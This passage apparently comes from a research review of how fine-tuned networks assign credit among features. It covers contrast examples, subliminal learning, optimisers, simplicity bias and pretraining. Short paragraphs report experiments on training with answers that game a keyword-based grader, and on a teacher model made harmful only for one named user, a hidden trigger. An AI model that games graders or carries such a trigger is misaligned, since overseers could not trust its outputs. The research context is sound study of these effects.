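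The constants a and c come from the penalty. If the network represents a feature strongly, a small coefficient is enough to produce a given effect, so the penalty is small. The task shapes the whole request and answer, while the name is a single word. Clarke and colleagues therefore assume that a is much smaller than c.

At the minimum, the derivatives with respect to t and m are both zero. Writing r for the part of the trait that neither feature explains, 1 − t − m, this gives

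(a + qk)t = nr and cm = nr

Each feature's credit is therefore inversely proportional to its cost. Solving for m gives the name's share, which Clarke and colleagues call L:

L = 1 / (1 + c/n + c/(a + qk))

The table uses their illustrative constants, a = 50 and c = 1,500, with 5,000 examples that carry the trait and perfectly matched contrast examples (q = 1).

| Contrast examples | Credit to the name | Credit to the task | Unexplained |
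|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.03 | 0.96 | 0.01 |
| 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| 5,000 | 0.63 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| 20,000 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.22 |
| 100,000 | 0.76 | 0.01 | 0.23 |

The contrast examples never mention Michael, but they raise the name's credit by penalizing the model for attaching the trait to the task. This effect is limited because L never exceeds 1/(1 + c/n), which is 0.77 here. With only 500 examples that carry the trait, the limit would be 0.25.

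An ordinary chat question from Michael contains the name but not the bird task, so the model predicts a trait of strength L. This makes a wrong prediction easy to miss. A model trained without contrast examples may fit the training data almost perfectly and still behave normally in conversation, because it has tied the trait to a task that rarely comes up.

Hermann and colleagues found almost no bias toward available features in linear models. This is compatible with the result for the ridge model, which is also linear, because the features in their data sometimes disagreed. Enough such cases determine the best linear fit, regardless of each feature's strength. If the features never disagree, the data don't determine how credit is divided between them, and even a small penalty can decide the split.

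### Bird names and patched digits

To the 600 examples with outdated bird names, Clarke and colleagues added up to 20,000 contrast examples with names from Audubon's book that are still in use. Qwen3-8B showed the nineteenth-century persona in 8.1% of its answers to general questions from Michael with no contrast examples, and in 71.9% with 20,000. Gemma-3-4b-it reached 77.3%. When users had other names, the rate stayed at or below 6.1%.

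The persona rates are probably too high, because the language model that judged the answers was lenient. One researcher read 220 answers from Gemma that the judge counted as nineteenth-century and found a coherent persona in only 55.5% of them. Many of the rest contained scraps of old-fashioned language. Even these scraps appeared only in answers to Michael, so the link to the name is more reliable than the exact percentages.

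An experiment with handwritten digits shows more directly which features get the credit. The researchers trained a small network to recognise all ten digits, then fine-tuned it on 500 images of the digits 0–4, each with a white patch in the bottom right corner and the label 7. The fine-tuning data also included 2,000 correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 without the patch. The network could therefore learn to predict 7 from the patch or from the shapes of the digits 0–4.

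The network mostly learned the digits' shapes. After fine-tuning, it classified 83.5% of unpatched 0–4 digits as "7", but only 9.8% of patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s. When the researchers then added 9,000 correctly labelled, unpatched 0–4 digits to the training data, the rate for patched 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s rose to 60.5%, while the network almost never classified unpatched versions of those digits as "7".

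Credit can also move when the trait isn't visible in the training examples. Clarke and colleagues told a copy of Qwen3-8B to reply only in German and had it continue number sequences for a user called Michael. They then fine-tuned the original Qwen3-8B on the copy's answers, which were lists of numbers with no German words. Models can pick up traits this way from text that seems unrelated, an effect called subliminal learning.

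When fine-tuned on only 5,000 of Michael's lists, the model never answered chat questions in German. With 100,000 ordinary lists for other users added, it answered 72.0% of Michael's questions in German and none of the other users' questions. It also learned to use five languages for five different names when the names were ones people associate with the languages, such as Pierre for French, although its "Swahili" was repetitive text. With common American names, it learned only German and French, which suggests that existing associations make it easier for the model to link a language to a name.

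The researchers measured how far the internal activity of two of these models had moved from the original's in the direction that an instruction to speak German produces. In the model trained only on Michael's lists, the shift was small for everyone, at 100 units for Michael and 51 for other users. In the model trained on the mixture, the shift was 600 units for Michael, and the change for other users was almost unrelated to German. The ridge model implies roughly this pattern, but the evidence comes from only one model of each type.

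In a less harmless case, the training answers exploited a flaw in how a task is graded, such as by filling a definition with keywords when the score depends on keyword density. Each answer came with a system prompt (a standing instruction to the model) that asked only for a passing grade. After training on these examples alone, 6.7% of Qwen3-8B's answers to unrelated questions under that prompt were harmful, compared with 4.3% before training. The rate rose to 15.7% when four in five training examples were ordinary answers to similar tasks under a standard assistant prompt. Under the standard prompt, the rate stayed near its original level.

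### Which contrast examples worked

The ridge model predicts that contrast examples work best when they share the task but lack the name and the trait. Clarke and colleagues tested this with training sets of 5,000 bird-name examples, 200 of them with outdated names. The table shows how often the answers to Michael had the nineteenth-century persona.

| Contrast examples | Qwen3-8B | Gemma-3-4b-it |
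|---|---|---|
| Modern names for the same birds | 60.1% | 74.3% |
| Other modern bird names | 41.0% | 45.7% |
| Names from Audubon's book still in use | 39.8% | 32.0% |

The best contrast examples used the same birds. Five of the modern names in that list were for the wrong species, and correcting them raised Qwen3-8B's rate to 77.5%. In separate runs with general instructions, such as a question about the jaguar's scientific name, at most one answer in 200 showed the persona.

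As contrast examples, names from Audubon's book that are still in use did no better than other modern names, and in Gemma they did worse. Contrast examples from the same book should discourage a rule such as "imitate Audubon", while modern names for the same birds leave the age of the name as the clearest difference. The second kind produced the stronger persona, as one would expect if the models were responding to the age of the names.

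In the German experiment, replacing every contrast list with general instructions reduced the rate to 0%. Replacing half of them reduced it from 33.6% to 28.4% or 10.4%, depending on who wrote the answers to the instructions. Removing the users' names from all examples also reduced the rate to 0% in each of nine settings, including some where it had been above 90%. Without the name, nothing in the prompt distinguished the German-speaking model's lists from the others.

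The grading experiment matches the prediction less closely. The harmful-answer rate was 15.7% with ordinary answers to similar tasks, 9.7% with a general instruction dataset called Alpaca, and 6.0% with school mathematics problems, compared with 6.7% without contrast examples. General instructions may have raised the rate here because the grading tasks are varied requests for poems, definitions and code, so a general dataset resembles them more than it resembles requests for birds.

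Which model writes the contrast examples can also matter. In another experiment, the researchers trained a teacher model to behave harmfully only when the user was called Michael, then had it write number lists. The fine-tuned model's rate of harmful answers to Michael peaked at 74.6% when the same teacher wrote the contrast lists for other users, but at 33.6% when the original model wrote them. The two models probably write lists in slightly different ways, so in the second case the teacher's style may have shared the credit with the name.

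### Training length and the optimiser

Adding contrast examples usually means more training steps, which could have caused the change by itself. In the German experiment, Clarke and colleagues trained on 5,000 of Michael's lists alone for as many steps as the largest mixture, and the rate stayed at 0%. Training on 100,000 of Michael's lists alone raised it to at most 4.0%. The digit runs all had 1,500 steps, so the network trained on each patched digit about 38 times without contrast examples and about eight times with 9,000 of them, yet the effect of the patch still grew.

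The control for bird names is weaker. Gemma trained on 100 outdated-name examples and 20,500 contrast examples showed the persona in 7.7% of its answers to Michael, compared with 77.3% after the same number of steps when 600 examples had outdated names. The comparison shows that extra steps and contrast examples are not enough with too few outdated names, but it does not show what 600 outdated names alone would do over the longer training.

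The optimiser mattered more than most details of the fine-tuning method. With AdamW, a variant of Adam, LoRA produced the German effect at every width from 1 to 64. Full fine-tuning with AdamW also produced it, though the effect later disappeared in six of nine runs. With plain stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which multiplies every gradient by the same learning rate, the effect never appeared. In the bird-name experiment, SGD gave a persona rate of 8.8% for Michael and 10.1% for other prompts, so the model had learned a little of the persona but had not tied it to the name.

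Blank, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) offer an explanation in *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation*, based on their experiments with number lists. The gradients contained a small but consistent push toward the trait. Under SGD, a few LoRA weights with far larger gradients than the rest dominated the updates, so this push had little effect. Adam divides each weight's step by the recent size of that weight's gradients, so small, steady gradients can still have an effect.

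In the earlier example with features of sizes 3 and 1, both weights would grow at the same speed under an idealised version of Adam. The strong feature would then contribute three times as much as the weak one instead of nine times, and the model's confidence given only the weak feature would be 78% instead of 62%. *The Rich and the Simple* (2025) reports a similar difference in small networks, where Adam learned a wider range of features than SGD. But Adam did not prevent starvation in Pezeshki and colleagues' experiment, so it seems to reduce the advantage of strong features without removing it. Clarke and colleagues caution that their SGD runs may have had too little training.

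Differences between optimisers can depend on which weights are free to change. Zhang and Liu (2026), in *The Conflict Between Logic and Memory*, trained small networks on a task with many irrelevant inputs. The networks performed at chance on the hardest part of the task under each of 20 optimiser settings. When they froze the first-layer weights attached to the irrelevant inputs, accuracy on that part rose from about 50% to between 68% and 71% for each of three main optimisers. In another task, similar freezing removed a 12-point advantage that Muon, a newer optimiser, had over SGD with momentum.

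### What the two-feature model leaves unexplained

The ridge model predicts that, without contrast examples, examples with the trait will have almost no effect on ordinary chat, however many there are. With the constants above, the name's credit would never exceed about 0.03. But Gemma, trained only on Michael's number lists, did start answering in German when given enough examples. It never did so after 15,000 examples, but its peak rate of German answers averaged 26% with 50,000, 76% with 100,000 and 100% with 200,000. It answered only Michael in German, so it had somehow learned to credit the name without seeing a contrast.

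The ridge formula also doesn't account for training in batches. With 500 of Michael's lists among 100,000 others, Qwen3-8B didn't learn the trait when each batch held 64 examples or fewer. It learned the trait in some runs with larger batches, which contained about one of Michael's lists on average. Adding more contrast examples could therefore weaken the effect by leaving fewer of Michael's lists in each batch, whereas the ridge formula predicts that extra contrast examples can only help.

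The best mixtures observed are also hard to reconcile with the model. For a training set of fixed size, the model predicts that the name gets the most credit when the share of examples with the trait is √q/(1 + √q), which is one half for perfectly matched contrast examples. The German effect peaked at about 30%, and the persona in Qwen3-8B was strongest when between 2% and 15% of the examples had outdated names. A peak in the Qwen3-8B range would require q to be about 0.03 or less, which is surprisingly close to the value for unrelated data even though the contrast examples made the same requests.

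A more basic limitation is that the model has no term for a change that affects every prompt, which can be the easiest change to learn. When the researchers left the correctly labelled 5s, 6s, 8s and 9s out of the digit experiment and used no contrast examples, the network called most digits "7", with or without the patch. Training Qwen3-8B on risky financial advice without contrast examples also made it give harmful answers to unrelated questions. For the same reason, the model can't describe the original GPT-4.1 result, since that training data had no user's name to attach the persona to.

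## Preference for simple rules

If simple features are the easiest for networks to use, simplicity bias would explain much of why networks learn one feature rather than another. Developers could also predict which rule a model will learn by listing the rules that fit the data and finding the simplest. That prediction requires a definition of "simple", and researchers use several.

### Several meanings of "simple"

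One measure of a rule's simplicity is description length, the number of bits in its shortest description. The ideal form of this measure is Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that computes the rule, but no procedure can calculate it for every rule. Other measures are based on the shape of the function. A simple function might be a polynomial of low degree, have low frequency (its output changes slowly as the input changes), or need few straight pieces to form the boundary between its yes and no answers. Another measure is the share of all possible weight settings that produce the function.

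Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, finds no consensus on how to define simplicity, but expects most definitions to agree in practice because each reflects how much information it takes to describe a function. These definitions can disagree even in the example of the four scientists. The table compares four of the 128 candidate rules. Its last column gives each rule's sensitivity, which is how often changing one attribute of a person changes the rule's answer.

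| The model favours people who have | Polynomial degree | Flat pieces in the boundary | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| any attributes or none | 0 | 0 | 0% |
| the attribute "British" | 1 | 1 | 33% |
| all three attributes | 3 | 1 | 25% |
| an odd number of the three | 3 | more than 1 | 100% |

The rule "British" is simpler than the rule "all three" when measured by degree, equally simple when measured by boundary, and slightly more complex when measured by sensitivity. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) cites evidence that transformers, the type of network behind most language models, favour functions with low sensitivity. *Quantifying and Optimizing Simplicity via Polynomial Representations* (2026) argues for judging simplicity by degree, partly because description length is hard to measure for a trained network.

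"Anyone at all" ranks as the simplest rule in all three columns, though few developers would want a model that learned it. The network that labeled most digits "7" in the patched-digit experiment had learned a similar rule.

### Why random weights tend to give simple functions

Suppose someone feeds random bits to a computer as a program. The chance of producing one particular program of k bits is 2⁻ᵏ, so results that have a short program turn up far more often than results that need a long one. Valle Pérez, Camargo and Louis (2018), in *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions*, applied a related argument to networks, with random weights in place of random bits. Under fairly general conditions, the probability P(f) that random weights produce a function f satisfies

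P(f) ≤ 2^(−aK(f) + b)

where K(f) approximates the function's description length, and a and b depend on the network but not on f. The bound doesn't prove that a network favours any functions over others. It says that if some functions are much more likely than others, the likely ones must be simple.

To test for this bias, the researchers used a small network with seven yes/no inputs. These inputs have 128 possible combinations, so there are 2¹²⁸, or about 3 × 10³⁸, functions the network might compute. Among ten billion random networks, some functions came up repeatedly, which would almost certainly not have happened if all functions were equally likely. A standard compression algorithm could shorten all the common functions considerably. A formula that fitted the frequencies well implies that the most common function has a probability of about 1%, and that probabilities span about 39 orders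 of magnitude.

Training does not draw weights at random. To link it to random sampling, Valle Pérez and colleagues assumed that stochastic gradient descent is almost equally likely to reach any of the weight settings that fit the data. It would then usually find a function that a large share of those settings produce.

Later work tested both the bias and this assumption. In *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023) weakened the bias by drawing the initial weights from a wider range, which works in networks with a particular activation function. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. The networks with the weaker bias made many more errors than the others when the target function was simple, and both kinds did poorly when it was complex.

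Even the weaker bias made the simplest functions about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one. Training still usually found a complex function, because the number of functions roughly doubles with each extra bit of description length. A network will therefore usually learn a simple function only if its preference for simplicity is strong enough to outweigh this growth.

Mingard and colleagues could predict the complexity of the functions that training found from how often random weights gave functions of each complexity and how well such functions fitted the data. This supports the assumption for their small networks. Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko (2026), in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis*, found that it fails when data are scarce. They estimated the accuracy of a typical network drawn at random from all those that fit the training images, then compared this with gradient descent. With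 30 training images, gradient descent was 21 to 30 percentage points more accurate on new images, depending on the network and dataset. With 600 images, the gap was 5 to 14 points.

The networks had only two possible values for each weight and were not pretrained, so the figures do not carry over to a language model. But narrow fine-tunes often use only a few hundred examples, and with that many examples, the share of parameter space a rule occupied was a poor guide to whether the networks would learn it.

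### Networks that used only the simplest feature

The best-known evidence that trained networks prefer simple features comes from *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020). The paper counts a feature as simpler if the boundary separating the classes needs fewer straight pieces. In one of its datasets, every example has 50 features, each of which predicts the label perfectly. A single cut along the first feature separates the two classes. Along each of the other 49, the classes alternate in five bands, so separating them takes four cuts.

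The researchers trained several kinds of network and then shuffled features between test examples. Shuffling the first feature left the networks guessing, while shuffling all 49 harder ones had no effect on their predictions. The networks learned the harder features well when the researchers removed the first one. The result was the same with 249 harder features. Similarly, four standard image networks used only the digit in images that joined a handwritten digit to a photograph of a car or truck.

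The networks preferred the simple feature even when it made them less accurate. In another dataset, the simple feature predicted the label 95% of the time, while the harder ones, now with seven bands, predicted it 100% of the time. The networks still used only the simple feature and scored about 95% on new examples. Combining several networks did not make them use the harder features, and neither did adversarial training, which trains a network on inputs altered to fool it.

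Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* that such experiments used partly artificial data because nobody had a general definition of a feature. They defined the term for networks with a single hidden layer and established the bias in those networks. Features in natural data are rarely as separate as they are in the artificial data.

More recent work suggests that the strength of the bias depends on the type of network. Paren compared transformers with multilayer perceptrons (MLPs), plain networks in which every unit in a layer connects to every unit in the next. Each feature was the parity of a hidden half of a string of bits, meaning whether that half contained an odd number of ones. Longer strings made the feature harder to learn. The transformers learned noisy features better than the MLPs did, but had trouble with complex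 ones, even when those were highly predictive and data was plentiful. The MLPs were better at learning complex features than noisy ones, and steadily improved with more data. The transformers also had about 35 times as many parameters and different training settings, so the type of network may not be the only cause of the difference. Still, the result is a reason not to assume that findings from small plain networks hold for language models.

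### A linear shortcut and an exclusive-or signal

Experiments like these show which feature a network uses, but not how it comes to use it during training. LaBonte and Muthukumar (2026), in *SGD Provably Prioritizes a Shortcut Spurious Feature in the XOR Model*, worked out the whole course of training for one case. Each input is a list of d values, each either +1 or −1. The label is +1 if the first two values differ and −1 if they match, which is the exclusive-or rule. The third value is the shortcut. It equals the label in most examples and has the opposite sign in the rest, a fraction λ of the data. The remaining values are noise. SGD trains a network with one hidden layer on fresh examples at every step.

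According to the theorem, the network learns the shortcut if λ is far below 1/log d. As d grows, its accuracy approaches 100% on the majority and 0% on the minority. This happens even when there are enough examples for the network to learn exclusive-or if the shortcut were absent.

Early in training, both features grow by similar proportions at each step, but the shortcut starts far ahead. Apart from slower-growing factors, the initial push toward the exclusive-or signal is √d times smaller, or ten times smaller when d is 100. Once the network gives the majority examples high scores for the right label, the exclusive-or signal stalls, much as a weak feature does in gradient starvation. The minority examples still have large errors, but there are too few to compensate.

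If λ stays fixed as d grows, the theorem no longer applies. The shortcut then stops growing when the typical score reaches

γ = ln((1 − λ)/λ)

because the pull from the minority examples now balances the push from the rest. In a simplified version with a single neuron, the signal goes on growing at the rate 2λ(1 − λ)γ and eventually overtakes the shortcut. The rate is 0.40 when the minority is 10% of the data but only 0.09 when it is 1%. In simulations with d = 100, the shortcut dominated when λ was 10%. With a large enough minority, some neurons picked up the exclusive-or signal at around step 500, while others kept the shortcut.

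When the features in a narrow fine-tune always occur together, λ is zero, so the rate is also zero and nothing in the data counteracts the simpler feature. Contrast examples act as the minority, and the formula suggests that a very small share of them may work only slowly.

### When the shortest rule is the wrong one

A learner that prefers simple rules can also miss the general rule when no feature is misleading. In an example from Yang and colleagues, the intended rule accepts a string if it consists of n zeros followed by n ones. The training data contain every string of zeros and ones up to four symbols long, each labeled correctly. Only 01 and 0011 are acceptable, so a rule that lists these two strings also fits all the data. The list can be shorter than instructions for checking the pattern, in which case a learner that picks the shortest rule would choose the list and reject 000111.

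Adding longer strings to the data would reverse this. Suppose the general rule takes 40 bits to state and the list takes one bit per symbol. For strings of up to four symbols, the list takes 2 + 4 = 6 bits. For strings of up to twelve symbols, it takes 2 + 4 + 6 + 8 + 10 + 12 = 42 bits, so the general rule is shorter. Adding more copies of the short strings would never have that effect. Similarly, repeating the favourite-people model's four names in new conversations gives no reason to prefer a general rule to a list.

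Yang and colleagues also looked for shortcuts in trained transformers. Two models learned to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions step by step. One could read everything written so far, while the other could read only the current subproblem. Both were almost perfect on calculations up to the longest length in training. On calculations 1.5 to 2 times as long, the first model got 14.2% right and the second got 99.6%. The full text contains patterns that hold only for short calculations, such as where an answer tends to appear, and the second model had no access to them.

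### True answers and consistent errors

If training favours short descriptions, a language model might favour correct answers over wrong ones. One rule generates all the correct answers to a set of sums, whereas the model has to memorise random mistakes one by one. However, a consistent false rule is about as short as the true one. Krestnikov (2026), in *Truth as a Compression Artifact in Language Model Training*, tested this idea by training small transformers from scratch on mathematics problems, each presented once with a correct solution and once with a wrong one.

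A model can give the correct answer a higher probability than any single error without preferring truth. For example, if errors can take ten forms and the model only reproduces the frequencies in its data, it might give the correct answer a probability of 50% and each wrong answer 5%. Krestnikov therefore added up the probabilities of all possible errors, and on this measure a model without a preference scores 50%.

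A model with 86 million parameters assigned 59.0% of the probability to the correct answers when the errors were random. When the errors followed one consistent false rule for each type of problem, it assigned them 48.8%, or 49.3% when the two answers were equally long. The model therefore modestly favored truth over random error but did not favor it over consistent error. Smaller models showed no preference on these data even when the errors were random. The contrast between random and consistent errors was much the same in models of up to three billion parameters, which used a different design.

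This pattern follows from the description-length argument, but a more direct test went against it. Krestnikov lengthened the false rule by having it add a number from a table to the correct product, and varied the size of the table. A larger table should have strengthened the preference for truth. Instead, the share of correct answers was 55.6% with one entry in the table, 51.9% with four, 52.6% with sixteen and 51.3% with 64. Krestnikov had concluded in an earlier version of the study that the preference rises with description length, but has withdrawn that claim. The one-entry result is also an exception to the main finding, because it involves a single consistent rule and the model still somewhat preferred the truth.

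The results did depend on whether the model could learn to predict the error. In a model with 474 million parameters, the share of correct answers was 54.9% when errors were random but 43.4% when one visible digit in the problem determined which error appeared. Part of that drop may reflect weaker arithmetic rather than a shift toward the false answers. Still, the experiments suggest that how easily a given network learns a rule is a better guide to which rule it will prefer than the rule's written length.

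### Using simplicity to forecast

Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, turned this idea into numbers. They assume that a network behaves as if it chose the rule with the lowest total cost

L + N × D

where L is the rule's description length in bits, N is the number of training examples, and D is the extra cost per example of predicting the labels with that rule rather than the best possible one. A simple but inaccurate rule is cheapest when there are few examples. A complex and accurate one becomes cheaper once the savings per example have paid for its greater length.

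Suppose a shortcut takes 1,000 fewer bits to describe than the intended rule, which is always right. If the shortcut fails on 10% of examples, correcting its errors takes about 0.47 extra bits per example, so the intended rule gives the shorter total description after roughly 2,100 examples. If it fails on 1%, that happens after about 12,400. If it never fails, as in underdetermined data, both rules have the same D, and the shortcut gives the shorter total description however many examples there are.

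To measure L, the researchers shuffled every feature except one, so that only that feature predicted the label, and trained networks on increasing amounts of the resulting data. Until a network has learned the feature, it predicts new labels worse than it eventually will, and the sum of this extra loss, in bits, is the estimate of L. By this definition, a rule is simple if the network learns it from few examples.

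The theory predicts the dataset sizes at which networks switch from one feature to another. A test of these predictions used images of handwritten digits that also had a colour and a small watermark. The network had to classify each digit as smaller or larger than 5. Colour was a simple but unreliable clue, while the watermarks were reliable but took many examples to learn. The predicted and observed dataset sizes had a correlation of 0.976. The switches were more gradual than the theory implies, since networks trained on close to the predicted amount of data used both features.

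This is the best evidence that simplicity can predict a result rather than explain it afterwards. The method does use learning to predict learning, but it measured each feature in isolation and predicted what happens when the features compete, so its predictions could have been wrong.

The method also makes explicit that a rule's simplicity depends on the language it is written in. In English, Goodman's "grue" has to be defined by combining colour and time, but in a language that had "grue" and its counterpart "bleen" as basic words, "green" would need such a definition. A rule's lengths in any two general programming languages differ by at most a fixed amount, the length of a program that translates between them. This limit is little help here, because the candidate rules in a narrow fine-tune may differ in length by less than that amount.

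For a pretrained model, the description language consists of the features it has already learned. "Answer as a Victorian would" takes many words to spell out in English, but it may have a very short description if the model already represents Victorian writing as a single feature. Similarly, the description of "nineteenth-century British scientist" could be as short as that of "British". Counting attributes, or words in an English description, would therefore be a poor way to rank the rules. Marty and colleagues suggest that pretraining shortens the descriptions of complex rules in this way, but they trained their own networks from random weights.

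The claim that models learn the simplest rule is almost impossible to refute unless researchers measure the rules' simplicity in advance. If the favourite-people model learned "British", one could call that rule the simplest by citing its polynomial degree, and if it learned "all three", one could do the same by citing its sensitivity.

To make a real forecast, a developer would need to measure, in bits, how hard each candidate rule is to learn for the particular model, optimiser and fine-tuning method. For "British", the developer would build a dataset in which British people of every era and profession are the model's favourites and people of other nationalities are not. They would fine-tune copies of the model on increasing amounts of this data to see how quickly the copies learn the rule. They would do the same for the other candidates, including combinations such as "British and scientists",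 and for memorising the four names. They would get D from how often each rule fails on the real training data. Before running the real fine-tune and its conflict test, they would record which rule they expect the model to learn and how large a difference in bits counts as decisive.

For a single small dataset, this takes far more work than training the model and testing it. It would be worthwhile only if the measurements from one model also applied to other datasets. Marty and colleagues didn't establish whether they do, because they tested only variations on one set of digit images.

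## What pretraining makes easy to learn

In 2020 and 2021, two research groups fine-tuned pretrained language models on ambiguous data and tried to explain which feature each model used. Both found that this depended heavily on pretraining.

Fine-tuning starts from the pretrained weights, so if a feature already has a strong signal in the model's internal activity, a small weight change can connect it to the output. A feature that the model represents weakly, or would have to compute from several others, needs larger changes and more examples. The easy feature therefore starts to reduce the loss first, and gradient starvation can then keep the model from learning the harder one. In an untrained network, this order depends on the network's design and the training data, but in a pretrained network it also depends on the pretraining data.

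### Measuring how easily a model can extract a feature

A probe is a classifier that researchers train to predict some property of a text from a language model's internal activity. By 2019, researchers had used probes to find much grammatical information in models such as BERT, which Google released in 2018. But behavioural tests repeatedly showed that the same models didn't use this information.

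*Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models* (Lovering, Jha and colleagues, 2021) starts from one such case. Researchers had fine-tuned BERT to judge whether one sentence implies another, and it classified "the lawyer followed the judge" as implying "the judge followed the lawyer" because the two sentences share all their words. In the training data, 90% of the pairs with this kind of overlap were real implications. A probe could recover who did what to whom from BERT with more than 90% accuracy, so the model relied on the overlap even though it had a better feature available.

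Accuracy is too coarse to explain this, because a probe can reach the same accuracy on two features after very different amounts of training. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (2020) proposed measuring the effort as well. Suppose someone wants to send 1,000 yes/no labels to a person who already has the sentences. Each label takes one bit to send without a probe. The sender transmits the first 100 labels this way, and both sides train a probe on them. The probe then predicts the next batch, and each label in it takes −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability the probe gave to the right answer. Both sides retrain on everything sent so far and continue. The table shows this calculation for two invented features.

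| Sentences | Easy feature, p | Bits | Hard feature, p | Bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | none | 100.0 | none | 100.0 |
| 101–200 | 0.90 | 15.2 | 0.60 | 73.7 |
| 201–400 | 0.98 | 5.8 | 0.75 | 83.0 |
| 401–1,000 | 0.99 | 8.7 | 0.99 | 8.7 |
| Total | | 129.7 | | 265.4 |

By the last batch the probe does equally well on both features, but the hard one has required twice as many bits in total. Researchers call a feature more extractable when it requires fewer bits, so extractability is one way to measure availability. *MultiContrievers* (2024) expresses it as the number of bits required without a probe divided by the number required with one, which gives 7.7 for the easy feature here and 3.8 for the hard one. Marty and colleagues use a similar measure that counts only the loss above the level a network eventually reaches.

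### Setting extractability against evidence

Lovering and colleagues compared features in pairs, each with an intended feature that always gives the right label and a shortcut that usually accompanies it. Contrast examples contain the shortcut without the intended feature and have the opposite label. They hypothesized that a model needs fewer contrast examples when the intended feature is easier to extract relative to the shortcut. They measured this relative ease by dividing the shortcut's description length by the intended feature's, so a higher ratio means the intended feature is relatively easier to extract.

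The first test used a small network without pretraining, which read sequences of ten numbers. The shortcut was the presence of the number 2, with a description length of about 400 bits. When the intended feature was the presence of the number 1, which is about as easy, the network made no errors once 0.1% of the training data were contrast examples. When the intended feature was "the first number equals the last", the network failed to learn that this alone decided the label, even when a large part of the data showed it. That feature had a description length of about 398,000 bits, almost twice the bits needed to send the 200,000 labels without a probe, because probes trained on the early batches overfitted and made confident mistakes.

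In the main experiment, pretrained models had to tell grammatical English sentences from ungrammatical ones. The researchers generated the sentences from simple grammars. In one dataset, the intended feature was whether the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut was whether the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wound the handyman" has both features. A contrast example changes the verb to "wounds", which makes the sentence ungrammatical but keeps the singular noun before the verb. Other shortcuts included the sentence's length, its tense and the presence of particular words.

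There were 20 such pairs of features. Each training set began with 2,000 examples in which the two features always agreed, and the researchers then added contrast examples at rates from 0% to 50%. For each pair, they recorded the lowest rate at which the fine-tuned model was almost perfect, with an F-score (a measure that combines missed cases and false alarms) above 0.99. The table gives the rank correlation between this rate and the ratio of description lengths. A value of −1 would mean that pairs with higher ratios always needed lower rates of contrast examples.

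| Model | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| BERT | −0.82 |
| RoBERTa | −0.74 |
| T5 | −0.67 |
| Network using GloVe word vectors | −0.58 |
| GPT-2 | −0.50 |

In most cases the ratio predicted behaviour better than the description length of either feature alone. So a developer needs to know what the intended feature competes with, as well as whether a model can easily extract it.

For some pairs, the intended feature was easier to extract than the shortcut, and the models learned it without contrast examples, even though the two always occurred together in training. A narrow fine-tune with underdetermined data is in the same situation, and in these cases the measurements correctly predicted which feature the models would learn.

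The correlations are still far from giving a reliable forecast. GPT-2 has the weakest, at −0.50, which leaves about three quarters of the variation in the ranking unexplained. It is also the only one of the five models that learned purely by predicting the next word, as the base models of current chat assistants do. The GloVe result is hard to interpret because that network could learn the intended feature in isolation for only 11 of the 20 pairs.

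Lovering and colleagues also let all of the model's weights change while measuring description length, so each probe was itself a series of small fine-tunes. This made the probes similar to the training whose outcome they predicted, so it would have been surprising if a feature that a model learns slowly on its own had easily beaten a competing feature. The researchers say they have not shown that extractability causes a model to use a feature. They suggest testing this by training a model on an intermediate task that makes a feature easier to extract, then checking whether the later fine-tune favours it.

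*Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* (2023) applied the method to reinforcement learning and found the same tendency when GPT-2 learned sentiment and toxicity tasks from rewards rather than example answers. *MultiContrievers*, a paper on search systems, cites a 2022 finding that the extractability of gender in a language model predicts how much gender bias the model shows when it sorts biographies by occupation.

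### How much pretraining it takes to change the choice

Lovering and colleagues used existing models, but Warstadt, Zhang and colleagues (2020) varied the pretraining in *Learning Which Features Matter*. They pretrained 12 versions of RoBERTa, a successor to BERT, on text from Wikipedia and self-published books, with three versions each for 1 million, 10 million, 100 million and 1 billion words. They also included the public RoBERTa-base, which was pretrained on about 30 billion words.

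They then built 20 ambiguous tasks by pairing each of four linguistic features with each of five surface features. The linguistic features depend on grammar. One is whether the main verb ends in "-ing", which is true of "Cats who eat mice are purring" but not of "Cats who are eating mice purr". The surface features depend only on the string of words and letters, such as whether the sentence contains "the" or has a capital letter on every important word. In the training data for each task, the two features always agreed.

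The conflict test used sentences in which the linguistic and surface features disagreed, generated from different templates so that a model could not succeed by recognising a familiar pattern. Warstadt and colleagues scored each model from 1, if it always followed the linguistic feature, to −1, if it always followed the surface feature. They also ran control tasks that involved only one feature, to check that a model could learn it, and left out the results of models that failed. They fine-tuned the 13 models 3,471 times in total.

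Most of the models passed the controls, except that those pretrained on less than 100 million words learned two of the linguistic features poorly. But when the linguistic and surface features agreed in every training example, all 12 of the smaller-data models mostly followed the surface feature. Only RoBERTa-base showed a consistent preference for the linguistic features, though it still used the surface feature much of the time.

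The researchers then replaced 0.1%, 0.3% or 1% of the training examples with contrast examples that supported the linguistic feature. The table shows roughly where each group of models switched.

| Words of pretraining | Share of contrast examples at the switch |
|---|---|
| 1 million | switch incomplete even at 1% |
| 10 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 100 million | between 0.3% and 1% |
| 1 billion | between 0.1% and 0.3% |
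| About 30 billion | already partway there at 0% |

In one task that set irregular past verbs against capitalisation, RoBERTa-base needed contrast examples in just 0.1% of the data, or ten sentences in 10,000, to adopt the linguistic rule. The models pretrained on 100 million and 1 billion words needed 1%, and those pretrained on 1 million never adopted it. In LaBonte and Muthukumar's theory, a very small minority of contrast examples acts slowly on a network that starts from random weights. Pretraining seems to have already taught RoBERTa-base much of what such a network would have to learn from those examples.

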